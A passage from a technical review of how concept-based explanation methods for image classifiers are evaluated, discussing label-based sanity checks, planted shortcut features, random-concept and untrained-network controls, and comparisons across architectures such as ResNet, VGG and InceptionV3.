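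The location results are poor. A map that highlighted the whole bird should beat chance, since every body part is on the bird. The map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's entire body, and one for "blue crown" highlighted the area around a leg. Aysel and colleagues partly blame correlations between features. If grey legs usually come with a certain plumage, a classifier trained on whole images can detect the plumage instead.

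The existence results are harder to interpret. When the researchers ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of the images. This fell to 49.3% when they multiplied the scores by the weights, and one reason may be that two negative numbers have a positive product. Suppose "white throat" scores −1.5 on a bird with a black throat, and its weight for the class is −2. It then contributes +3, because the lack of a white throat is evidence for this class. The metric counts this as an error. In one of the paper's examples, "white throat" is the top concept for an American redstart with a black throat. The calculation could be sound in such cases, although a list of concepts that omits the sign of the score would still mislead readers.

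Global importance has a similar problem. The scores vary widely, down to −0.63 for "black eye colour", although Aysel and colleagues expect a meaningful explanation to score near 1. But sensible weights can score well below 1. If a concept belongs to 20 of the 200 classes, and the final layer gives it a weight of +1 for those and −1 for the rest, the cosine similarity between the weights and the labels is √(20/200), or about 0.32. Adding the same constant to a concept's weight for every class also changes this similarity but leaves every softmax probability unchanged.

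Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is. The location test is a good sanity check because a heat map for "leg" should include the leg.

### When the labels are the wrong standard

A network may also fail to match the labels because it doesn't recognise birds by the parts that people name. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues compared how easily models learn concepts and classes. They measured how well a model ranks images with a concept or class above images without it (average precision), adjusted for how common each concept or class is. On the bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for classes. On photographs of scenes, it was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door,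 all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

If a network recognises a species far more reliably than it recognises a hooked beak, it probably didn't identify the species from the beak. The comparison favours the classes, because their figures come from networks trained to recognise them, whereas the concepts were predicted by a linear model from another network's features. For scenes, however, using features from a scene network made no significant difference.

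Suppose a network identifies a bird species by a fine speckled texture all over its body. A faithful method would return that texture, with a heat map covering the whole bird. If the annotators had no label for it, the nearest label might be "speckled wing", and the concept could fail the location test. A less faithful method could pass by returning a neat outline of the wing. Annotations can therefore show whether a named concept matches the thing it is named after. That is a fair test of a bottleneck, whose concepts have names from the start, but it is less fair to ICE or CRAFT, which leave the naming to the viewer.

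In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas compare how well directions agree with labels and how much they influence the output. They used a ResNet18 trained on scenes, with 448 directions per method. The regions that a direction picked out had the matching label 25% of the time for PCA, 67% for NMF and 82% for their own method. But the network's average sensitivity to the directions was highest for PCA (0.73), followed by NMF (0.69) and their own method (0.61). A PCA direction that mixes several patterns may affect many classes at once, so high sensitivity doesn't prove that an explanation is good. Still, choosing a method by its agreement with labels could mean choosing directions that matter less to the network.

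Concept labels don't determine which direction is correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained TCAV vectors for 32 concepts on each of two collections of photographs. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately trained some concept vectors to be wrong. They first trained a classifier to detect, say, horses from a ResNet50's activations, and collected 50 pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second classifier to separate these pictures from other pictures without horses. Although the second classifiers were trained without any pictures of the concept, they detected it with an average accuracy of 74% over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing.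 The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that concept vectors rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. Their vector for "car", for example, seemed to respond to roads and vegetation. The experiment shows that accuracy is weak evidence of a correct vector, but probably overstates the role of backgrounds. The second classifier was trained on examples selected by the first, so it partly learns to copy the first. Some of the misclassified images may also have shown cows, which share real features with horses.

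### Features planted in the training data

Researchers can avoid labels by deciding in advance what the network will depend on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images that it had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as dependent on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that had the signal in training, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

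When the researchers tested for them, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also produced few false alarms on normal networks. For the hand X-rays, the researchers also tested six concepts that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between normal networks and those that depended on a planted signal, so they would not have alerted an analyst who didn't already suspect a shortcut.

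A study with 200 participants had a similar result. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier had a planted shortcut, people with TCAV explanations gave it a median rating of 3 if they hadn't been told about possible shortcuts and 2 if they had. People without explanations gave it a median of 4 in both cases. Of the three explanation methods in the study, only TCAV led people to reject the classifier, and only when they had been told about possible shortcuts.

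Automatic concept extraction ought to help when users don't know which spurious signal to look for. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE to expose any signal that its segmentation step can isolate, which would include a visible tag but not an imperceptible signal such as blur. In their own check, however, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

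The study tested only this step of ACE, and the later steps could make matters worse. ACE filters out rare clusters, so it would probably discard a tag isolated in only 25% of the images. ICE and CRAFT don't need an outline around a feature, so they might do better on blur, but the study did not include them. Even if they found the blur, someone would still have to notice that the prototypes all have blurred backgrounds. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) lists this as a drawback of automatic discovery, which saves the work of labelling but leaves a person to find out which direction represents the artefact.

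Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, varied the planted link between letters and classes. They pasted the letter U or Z into pictures of cars and planes and trained three small networks. For the first network, every car had a U and every plane a Z. For the second, the letters were random, and for the third, every car had a Z and every plane a U. The importance of U for "car" should fall from positive to negative across the three networks. It did for their method, U-ACE, and for other methods they tested.

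U-ACE, which is not a version of ACE despite its name, scores concepts from a list of words. It uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, and gives less weight to concepts whose scores are uncertain. This helped when Piratla and colleagues added up to 50 irrelevant animal names to the 12 original concepts. U-ACE still ranked the original concepts high, but two methods based on post-hoc bottlenecks ranked them lower as the list grew.

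Knowing which letters were added to the training images doesn't establish what the network learned. A network trained on cars marked with a U and planes marked with a Z could classify by the wheels instead of the letters. Adebayo and colleagues rule this out by adding the signal to new images and counting how many switch class, a check that any experiment of this kind should include.

Piratla and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. For each of 40 ImageNet classes, annotators had already identified a misleading feature, such as a door in pictures of doormats. With 2,020 candidate words, U-ACE listed the known feature among its top 50 concepts for 36 classes, and the two bottleneck methods did so for 31 and 29. A random list of 50 words would include it for only about one class on average. But the test does not count false alarms, and a user would have to sort through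 the other 49 words on each list.

A network's dependence on a tag that alone determines the class is about the easiest kind to find, so a method that misses it has clearly failed. Finding it is weaker evidence that the method works on ordinary networks, which may combine many weak and overlapping cues.

### Synthetic data with known directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues generated artificial feature maps so they would know the concept vectors themselves. Each map has two positions and eight channels. Three concept directions and two irrelevant ones, all chosen at random, determine the channel values. A map's class depends on which two concepts are strong in it. The researchers added 10 to every channel to keep the values positive, and trained a small network that classified 96% of the maps correctly.

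The direction in which a concept changes a network's activations (its writing direction) can differ from the direction used to measure the concept (its reading direction). Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activations and an irrelevant pattern adds (1, 1). To measure the concept alone, we have to subtract the second channel from the first, so the reading direction is (1, −1). Its cosine similarity with the writing direction is only 0.71, though both are correct. The vectors in P, which rebuild the feature map, are writing directions, while a TCAV vector is a reading direction. A test against known directions therefore has to compare each vector with a known direction of the same kind.

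Their method, which looks for both directions without labels, recovered the three concepts almost perfectly. They argue that NMF, k-means and PCA could not do so, and that no experiment is needed to prove it. NMF forbids negative entries, which the true directions contain. PCA requires directions at right angles, and the true directions are not. The added 10 pulls the k-means centres towards positive values.

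This rules out an exact solution, but the other methods could still come close. If the three directions were at right angles and k-means grouped the positions correctly, subtracting the overall mean from the cluster centres would give vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the true ones. The comparison would have been worth running. Doumanoglou and colleagues also generated the data according to their method's assumptions, so its success shows that it works when those assumptions hold.

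### Random concepts

A concept bottleneck can classify well even if its concepts mean nothing. In our worked example, P1 and P2 contribute 1 and 5 to class A's rebuilt logit of 6. Suppose we replace P1 and P2 with two arbitrary directions, (1, −1, 1) and (2, 1, −1). The average rebuilt activation is (2, 2, 3), which scores 3 on both. If we give these scores weights of 2.25 and −0.25, the logit is still 6.75 − 0.75 = 6. The same weights reproduce class A's logit for any mixture of P1 and P2, because the two scores are enough to locate any point in the plane that P1 and P2 span.

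*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, shows that this also happens with real networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Meaningful concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones. The theory applies only when there are at least as many random concepts as dimensions in which the activations vary, so this control matters most for long lists, and high accuracy would be more impressive with five concepts.

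The problem arises because the final classifier learns to undo the random mixing. SURF's randomisation check exposed a similar weakness in ConceptSHAP's trained surrogate.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then replaced the trained classifier with a fixed rule that maps correct concepts to correct classes. They used *Elements*, a set of artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. The table compares the trained classifier with the fixed rule for concepts learned in different ways. CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO are existing vision models that supplied the concept labels automatically.

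| How the concepts were learned | Concept labels predicted correctly | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

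The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy does not show whether the concepts are right. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule does little better than guessing, which would be correct 2.8% of the time. Random labelling errors do little harm because they cancel out during training, but systematic errors, such as labelling a boat whenever there is water, do not cancel out.

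The share of concept labels predicted correctly is not a reliable guide either. With Grounding DINO, 85% of the labels are correct but the predicted class is almost always wrong, while with DINOv3, 58% are correct and the class is usually right. Most concepts are absent from any given image, so a detector that seldom reports a concept can get most labels right and still miss the features that determine the class.

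The fixed rule is a stricter test, but it needs data in which the concepts define the classes. Few real datasets have this property. A random bottleneck of the same size works with any dataset and gives the accuracy that meaningful concepts have to beat.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need a similar control. If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced it.

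The paper's own demonstration uses a language model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal values correlated with whether the review was positive, and a classifier trained on its activations did better than chance. The correlations would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. For images, the paper cites earlier work in which heat maps still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the network's weights. It does not test ACE, ICE or CRAFT on an untrained image classifier.

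Even in an untrained network, random filters respond similarly to similar patches, so clustering their activations would presumably group patches of blue sky together. People might then recognise the concept easily, although the network had learned nothing. The studies by Zhang, Grobrügge and their colleagues did not include an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of their recognition scores came from training.

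TCAV's significance test may not help either, because it replaces the concept pictures with random ones but leaves the network unchanged. With a linear head, the TCAV score for "striped" is always 0% or 100%, even if the network's weights are random. If training the concept vector repeatedly gives similar vectors, the score will be the same every time, which counts as significant. The result would be true, since stripes would raise or lower the untrained network's "zebra" output, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about zebras.

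The control takes little compute for methods that explain an existing network. The tester randomises the weights, runs the same method and compares the scores. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20. Randomising only some of the layers, or using a partly trained network, can help show where a result comes from.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing this kind of test a low bar. A concept that appears only in the trained network must come at least partly from training, but the network may encode it without using it to predict the class in question. If the network contains more than one sufficient set of features, like the husky's ears and fur, several incompatible explanations may also pass, and comparing the network with random ones would not help to choose between them.

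## Comparisons across network architectures

The random-network control compares a trained network with random networks of the same design. A ResNet and an Inception network differ in design, and usually also in training, accuracy and feature map size. A method's lower score on Inception therefore does not necessarily mean that Inception's concepts are harder to extract.

### What differs between the networks

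VGG networks stack plain convolutional layers. ResNet adds shortcuts, which carry a block's input past its layers and add it to their output. Wide ResNets have more channels inside each block, and ResNeXt splits a block's filters into parallel groups. Inception applies filters of several sizes side by side and joins the results. In DenseNet, each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. MobileNet, designed for phones, saves computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels.

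The table gives the last feature map of the standard versions.

| Network | Channels | Grid | After the feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, VGG19 | 512 | 7 × 7 | Three fully connected layers |
| ResNet18, ResNet34 | 512 | 7 × 7 | Average pooling, one linear layer |
| ResNet50, Wide ResNet50 and 101, ResNeXt101 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | Average pooling, one linear layer |
| InceptionV3 | 2,048 | 8 × 8 | Average pooling, one linear layer |
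| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 7 × 7 | Average pooling, one linear layer |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 7 × 7 | Average pooling, one linear layer |

Any of these differences can change a score. With 32 concepts, a method must compress ResNet18's activation vectors 16-fold and ResNet50's 64-fold. InceptionV3 takes larger input images, so its concept maps have 64 positions instead of 49. The head matters most, because only a linear head guarantees that a concept has the same weight for every image. VGG's head passes the whole grid through two layers with ReLU before the final linear layer, so a concept's weight at VGG's last feature map can differ from image to image.

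ICE and CRAFT need non-negative activations because they use NMF. In a standard DenseNet121, the last normalisation layer produces negative values, which a ReLU removes just before pooling. Neither method can therefore be used on activations taken before that ReLU.

### Faith scores on six networks

Akpudo and colleagues ran TraNCE on six networks, using nine ImageNet classes and up to 32 concepts. For each class, they report a Faith score and a plus-or-minus figure. If this figure is again half the gap between fidelity and spectral coherence, subtracting it from the score gives fidelity and adding it gives coherence. The averages below leave out the tiger cat class, whose scores duplicate the macaw's.

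| Network | Listed accuracy | Mean Faith | Range over classes | Implied fidelity | Implied coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.9% | 96.9% | 92.4–98.8% | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 77.8% | 95.9% | 91.9–97.3% | 93.4% | 98.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 80.2% | 95.4% | 91.2–99.0% | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| ResNet18 | 76.8% | 95.2% | 90.8–97.9% | 91.7% | 98.7% |
| ResNeXt101 | 77.6% | 94.8% | 92.2–97.7% | 91.3% | 98.3% |
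| Wide ResNet101 | 78.5% | 93.1% | 89.8–95.8% | 88.4% | 97.7% |

The best and worst networks are 3.8 points apart on Faith. Most of this gap comes from fidelity, where the difference is 6.2 points, compared with 1.4 for coherence.

Within a single network, the classes differ by 5 to 8 points, so the choice of classes can easily change the ranking of the networks. InceptionV3 is the clearest case. It averages 98.6%, the highest of the six networks, on the four classes (kelpie, chihuahua, macaw and eagle) that Akpudo and colleagues used for their detailed comparison of extraction methods. On the other four classes it averages 92.2%, the lowest.

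ResNet50, the other network in that detailed comparison, also does better on the same four classes, with 98.5% against 95.2%. For the remaining networks, the difference is at most 1.7 points. Akpudo and colleagues note that variational autoencoders are sensitive to their settings. They may have tuned those settings on the four classes, or picked classes that happened to work well.

ResNet50 and the two wide ResNets come closest to a controlled comparison, since all three have a linear head and 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. Wide ResNet50 scores 1 point lower than ResNet50 on average, but it is 5.6 points worse for the cassette and 4.9 points better for the birdhouse, so width has no consistent effect here.

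Depth looks more important. Wide ResNet101 scores lower than Wide ResNet50 on all eight classes, by 2.8 points on average. If two networks were equally good and the classes were independent, one would score higher on all eight in only 1 of 128 comparisons, on average. But six networks make 15 pairs, so the chance of finding such a result for at least one pair could be as high as 12%.

The comparison also uses only one trained copy of each network, and the scores seem to vary between runs of the extraction. The paper's three scores for the eagle on InceptionV3 range from 96.7% to 99.6%, a spread three quarters as large as the gap between the best and worst networks.

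Accuracy doesn't explain the ranking. The correlation between listed accuracy and mean Faith is only about 0.1, although some of the accuracies look doubtful. Akpudo and colleagues list 76.8% for the pretrained ResNet18 from Torchvision, a standard library of vision models, but this network usually gets just under 70%. They also list a higher accuracy for ResNet50 than for three larger networks in the same family. These figures are worth checking against Torchvision's own.

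The surrogate also changes with the network. The size of TraNCE's autoencoder depends on the number of channels, so it has more than 15 times as many weights for a 2,048-channel network as for ResNet18. ResNet18's middling score could therefore reflect either its milder compression or its much smaller autoencoder.

Akpudo and colleagues found about the same number of clearly contrasting concepts on each network, between 18.5 and 19.5 out of 32 on average. This is weak evidence that the networks produce equally redundant concepts, because the test applies one fixed threshold to the spread of the concept weights, and that spread depends on the scale of a network's logits.

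### The same methods on InceptionV3

The ranking of the extraction methods is more stable than that of the networks. The table gives their mean Faith scores over the four classes in the detailed comparison.

| Method | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| TraNCE | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| CRAFT | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| ICE with PCA | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| ICE with NMF | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| ACE | 95.0% | 94.2% |

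Every method scores within a point of its ResNet50 result, and the ranking is the same. The gaps between the top methods are still too small to show which is best.

The mean Faith score for Grad-CAM heat maps rises from 62% on ResNet50 to 88% on InceptionV3, almost entirely because their coherence rises from 33% to 82%. This is not enough to conclude that InceptionV3 suits heat maps better, because the InceptionV3 results contain an error. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should agree on InceptionV3, as they do on ResNet50, because the two networks have the same kind of head. But the table shows the coherence values for the macaw and the eagle swapped between the two methods, so at least one method's pair of values is wrong.

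### One task on three networks

Kumar and Ahuja held the task constant by fine-tuning a ResNet50, a VGG11 and an InceptionV3 on Caltech-101. They then applied SURF, which multiplies each concept's score by its importance, sums the products and compares the total with the network's output. The table gives the probability error and, in brackets, the share of labels kept.

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG11 | InceptionV3 |
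|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 (99.2%) | 0.567 (62.4%) | 0.226 (72.0%) |
| MCD | 0.426 (99.4%) | 0.738 (83.3%) | 0.327 (89.1%) |
| ICE | 0.628 (98.9%) | 0.616 (93.7%) | 0.595 (50.3%) |
| CRAFT | 0.878 (90.6%) | 0.844 (51.0%) | 0.652 (8.4%) |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 (6.3%) | 0.884 (1.1%) | 0.754 (9.7%) |
| CDISCO | 0.932 (0.2%) | 0.936 (0.4%) | 0.847 (1.5%) |

The six methods rank in the same order by probability error on all three networks, except that ICE ranks above MCD on VGG11. This is good evidence that the sparse autoencoder's lead on this task doesn't depend on ResNet50. But the results on the other networks don't support the idea that any of the methods is faithful, since even the sparse autoencoder misplaces more than half of the probability on VGG11.

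The share of labels kept is far less stable across networks. CRAFT keeps nine labels in ten on ResNet50 and fewer than one in ten on InceptionV3, although its probability error is lower on InceptionV3. Someone who tested CRAFT on only one of these networks and reported only labels could judge its fidelity high or low, depending on the network.

Whether VGG11 is harder to explain than ResNet50 also depends on the measure. The sparse autoencoder's logit error is 1.04 on ResNet50, 0.47 on VGG11 and 0.35 on InceptionV3, so VGG11 is easier by this measure. It is much harder by probability error. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that small logit errors matter more for VGG11 and InceptionV3 because these models spread their probabilities in a more nuanced way.

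Suppose, for example, that a surrogate for a two-class network underestimates the gap between the two logits by 1. If the true gap is 6, the leading class's probability drops from 99.8% to 99.3%. If the true gap is 1, it drops from 73% to 50%. The logit error is the same in both cases, but the probability error is much larger for the less confident network.

SURF works only at the final linear layer, which is a complication for VGG11. In a standard VGG, this layer receives 4,096 numbers with no spatial grid, so a concept there has no position to highlight in the photograph. In ResNet50, this layer comes right after average pooling, so the user can still see which positions contributed.

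### When the task changes too

On MobileNetV2, MCD has a lower logit error (2.83) than the sparse autoencoder (3.16), which reverses their order on ResNet50. But MobileNetV2 was also trained for a different task. Kumar and Ahuja trained it to detect which of 40 attributes, such as a smile or brown hair, are present in celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset.

The difference in task alone could explain the reversal. Both methods find five concepts per output, which would give the autoencoder 200 in total on CelebA, but it can use only five for any one activation vector. Five concepts have to describe one object on Caltech-101 but 40 attributes of the same face on CelebA, where MCD has five separate subspaces for each attribute. A fair test of MobileNetV2 would require training it on Caltech-101, or training ResNet50 on CelebA.

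The other results on this task need a better baseline than a coin toss. CRAFT agrees with the network on only 19.6% of the attributes, probably because its concept scores and importance values are never negative. Their products can't add up to a negative number, so the surrogate would predict that nearly every attribute is present.

If that is what happened, the network treats about a fifth of the attributes as present, and a surrogate that always predicted "absent" would match it about 80% of the time. MCD (96.6%) is clearly better than that baseline. ICE (76.1%) and the sparse autoencoder (81.9%) are not, although Kumar and Ahuja count both as clearly better than chance.

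A third task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and mixes information between all of them at every layer. ICE and CRAFT cannot run on it because its activations can be negative. ConceptSHAP handles only classification, and MCD doesn't work with this type of network.

The remaining methods in the comparison are the sparse autoencoder and CDISCO. The sparse autoencoder's surrogate differs from the network's age estimate by 3.67 years on average, while CDISCO is off by 32.6 years. The network's estimate differs from the true age by 5.14 years. These results show which methods can run on a transformer, but not whether transformers are harder to explain than convolutional networks, because no convolutional network was tested on the same task.

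Training several networks on each of several tasks can separate the effect of the network from that of the task. Researchers did this in 2023 with a protocol for evaluating heat maps, which measured how well the maps covered labelled parts. They trained VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 once each on birds and on celebrity faces. The concept method by Yeh and colleagues did poorly on the birds and was competitive only on the faces, which suggests that the difference came from the task rather than the network.

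Under the same protocol, the researchers tuned the threshold for turning a map into a region separately for each case, and the best values varied widely. On faces, ProtoPNet's best threshold was nine times as high for ResNet50 as for DenseNet121, while on birds it was seven times as high for DenseNet121 as for ResNet50. A single threshold would have favoured some networks by accident.

### Depth within one network

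Comparing layers of one network avoids differences in training and accuracy but has other problems. When Akpudo and colleagues moved the cut up to three layers earlier, TraNCE's Faith score fell on the networks they tried. Using 32 concepts instead of 8 raised the score only slightly. They conclude that deeper layers provide better features.

Part of the fall may have a simpler cause. An earlier cut leaves more layers before the output, and small reconstruction errors can grow as they pass through those layers. Compression is a less likely cause because going back one stage in ResNet50 halves the number of channels, so 32 concepts have to compress each vector only 32-fold instead of 64-fold. To separate the explanations, a tester could measure the reconstruction error at the cut as well as the error in the logits. If only the logit error grew with an earlier cut, the later layers would be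 amplifying the reconstruction error.

Boubekki and Clemmensen tested the effect of layer depth in a ResNet34 by using concepts to classify images. They found a few prototype vectors per class with k-means, assigned each grid position to the nearest prototype, and chose the class with the most positions. One version used only the last block of layers, while the other enlarged the outputs of the last three blocks to a common grid and joined them.

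| Test accuracy | Digits (MNIST) | Everyday objects (STL10) | Birds (CUB-200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Concepts from the last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Concepts from the last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Adding earlier blocks lowers the score by less than 1 point on digits but by more than 22 on birds, so the effect of depth depends heavily on the task. Boubekki and Clemmensen explain that earlier features make the classes less distinct. But adding these blocks also gives the user more detailed maps.

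Another possible explanation is their formula, which scales each block's output to length 1 and then divides it by the number of channels before joining the blocks. The last three blocks of a ResNet34 have 128, 256 and 512 channels. If the code follows the formula, the final block contributes only about 5% of the squared length of the joined vector. K-means uses squared distances, so the final block would barely affect the clustering, even though it classifies best. Giving the three blocks equal weight would be an easy way to test this explanation.

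Concepts in later layers also tend to be more visually coherent, though the evidence is patchy. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured coherence with their C²-score, which uses the vision model DINOv2 to compare the regions that activate a concept. They scored single channels and the concepts that FaCT extracts.

| Network and images | Layer | Single channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | Block 3 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
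| ResNet50, ImageNet | Block 4 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| ResNet34, birds | Block 3 of 4 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet34, birds | Block 4 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

On ImageNet, extraction adds 0.28 for both networks. This is evidence that the method works across designs, but it does not show that the designs are equal, because the two rows use different blocks. The bird rows allow a cleaner comparison of layers because they share one network and one set of photographs. In those rows, the last block scores higher for both channels and concepts.

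The scores of 0.32 for ResNet34 and 0.09 for ResNet50 are not enough to conclude that ResNet34 has more coherent channels. All the photographs in the bird test show birds, so two unrelated channels that respond to any part of a bird will pick out fairly similar regions. Subtracting the score of a random concept removes only some of this similarity, because random regions also include background.

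FaCT's settings also vary with depth. On ImageNet, its autoencoders allow 16 active concepts per position in the last block of ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and 32 in earlier blocks. Earlier layers needed more active concepts per image to reach the same accuracy. A user who wants a short explanation would therefore choose a late layer, even if the early concepts were just as clear.

Early concepts are better in some respects. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues retrained DenseNet121's autoencoders with different limits on the number of active concepts, the concepts from the second block were slightly more stable (0.76) than those from the last (0.70). A larger share of the concepts in earlier blocks also belonged to many classes, which is a drawback for explaining one class but helps in finding out why a network confuses two.

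### Redesigning one network

The most direct evidence that design affects visual coherence comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 version of Inception. Researchers studying its individual neurons (also called channels) found many that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

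If superposition is the cause, single channels make poor concepts and users need an extraction method. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides evidence for using one. Sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers split some mixed neurons into clearer parts and revealed curve detectors that nobody had seen among the individual neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network. The original design had faults that overloaded the later layers. After the kind of architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

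Cammarata also trained versions of the new design that differed 300-fold in size, and all of them were broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

This comparison is better controlled than any between ResNet and Inception, since size and data stay the same. It implies that a method's visual coherence score may depend as much on the network as on the method. ICE or a sparse autoencoder might add little to the single channels of the redesigned network but seem indispensable on the original.

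However, this measure differs from the others in this section. Judging a neuron easy to interpret is not the same as matching its prototypes in a blind test, and Cammarata warns against treating any single cleanliness score as precise. Applying the C²-score to the channels of both versions would make the result easier to compare with the other evidence. It would also be worth checking whether extraction still improves the score on the new version, as it does on FaCT's ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

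The essay also covers language models, which have been the subject of most of the public argument. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' workings. Neither objection concerns the comparison between the two versions of InceptionV1. Even if that result holds, readable neurons would still have to be tested for relevance in the same way as any other concept.

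### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start by training all the networks on the same images, with the same procedure and several random seeds. Two copies of ResNet50 that differ only in their seed may get different scores, so a difference between ResNet50 and InceptionV3 means little unless it is larger than the differences between seeds.

Accuracy is harder to equalise. Stopping the better network's training early would match the accuracies but change the network that people use. It seems better to leave the networks unchanged and report results twice, once for all test images and once for those that every network classifies correctly with similar confidence. If a gap between networks disappears in the second set, differences in accuracy or confidence probably caused it.

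The tester should cut each network after the last ReLU and before pooling. VGG has no equivalent point with a linear head after it, so the tester would have to replace its head with pooling and a linear layer and retrain it, or leave VGG out. Using 32 concepts reduces 2,048 channels by a larger factor than 512 channels, so the tester could report scores for a fixed number of concepts and also the number each network needs to reach a given reconstruction error.

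Raw logit errors should not be compared between networks, because logits have no common scale. Dividing each error by that of a trivial surrogate for the same network would help. On Kumar and Ahuja's ResNet50, a random explanation has a logit error of 3.17, so the sparse autoencoder's relative error is 0.33 and MCD's is 0.82. The same calculation for VGG11 and InceptionV3 would show whether their smaller logit errors reflect higher fidelity. A surrogate that always returns the average logits for a class would be a stricter baseline and require almost no computation.

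Finally, eight classes are too few to detect small differences between networks. The difference in Faith between ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50 has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across classes. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point at the 5% significance level would require testing both networks on the same set of roughly 100 classes. TraNCE trains a new autoencoder for every class and network, so six networks would require 600 autoencoders, not counting repeats with new seeds. Methods that share their concepts across classes need only one extractor per network, so they make a comparison on this scale much easier.
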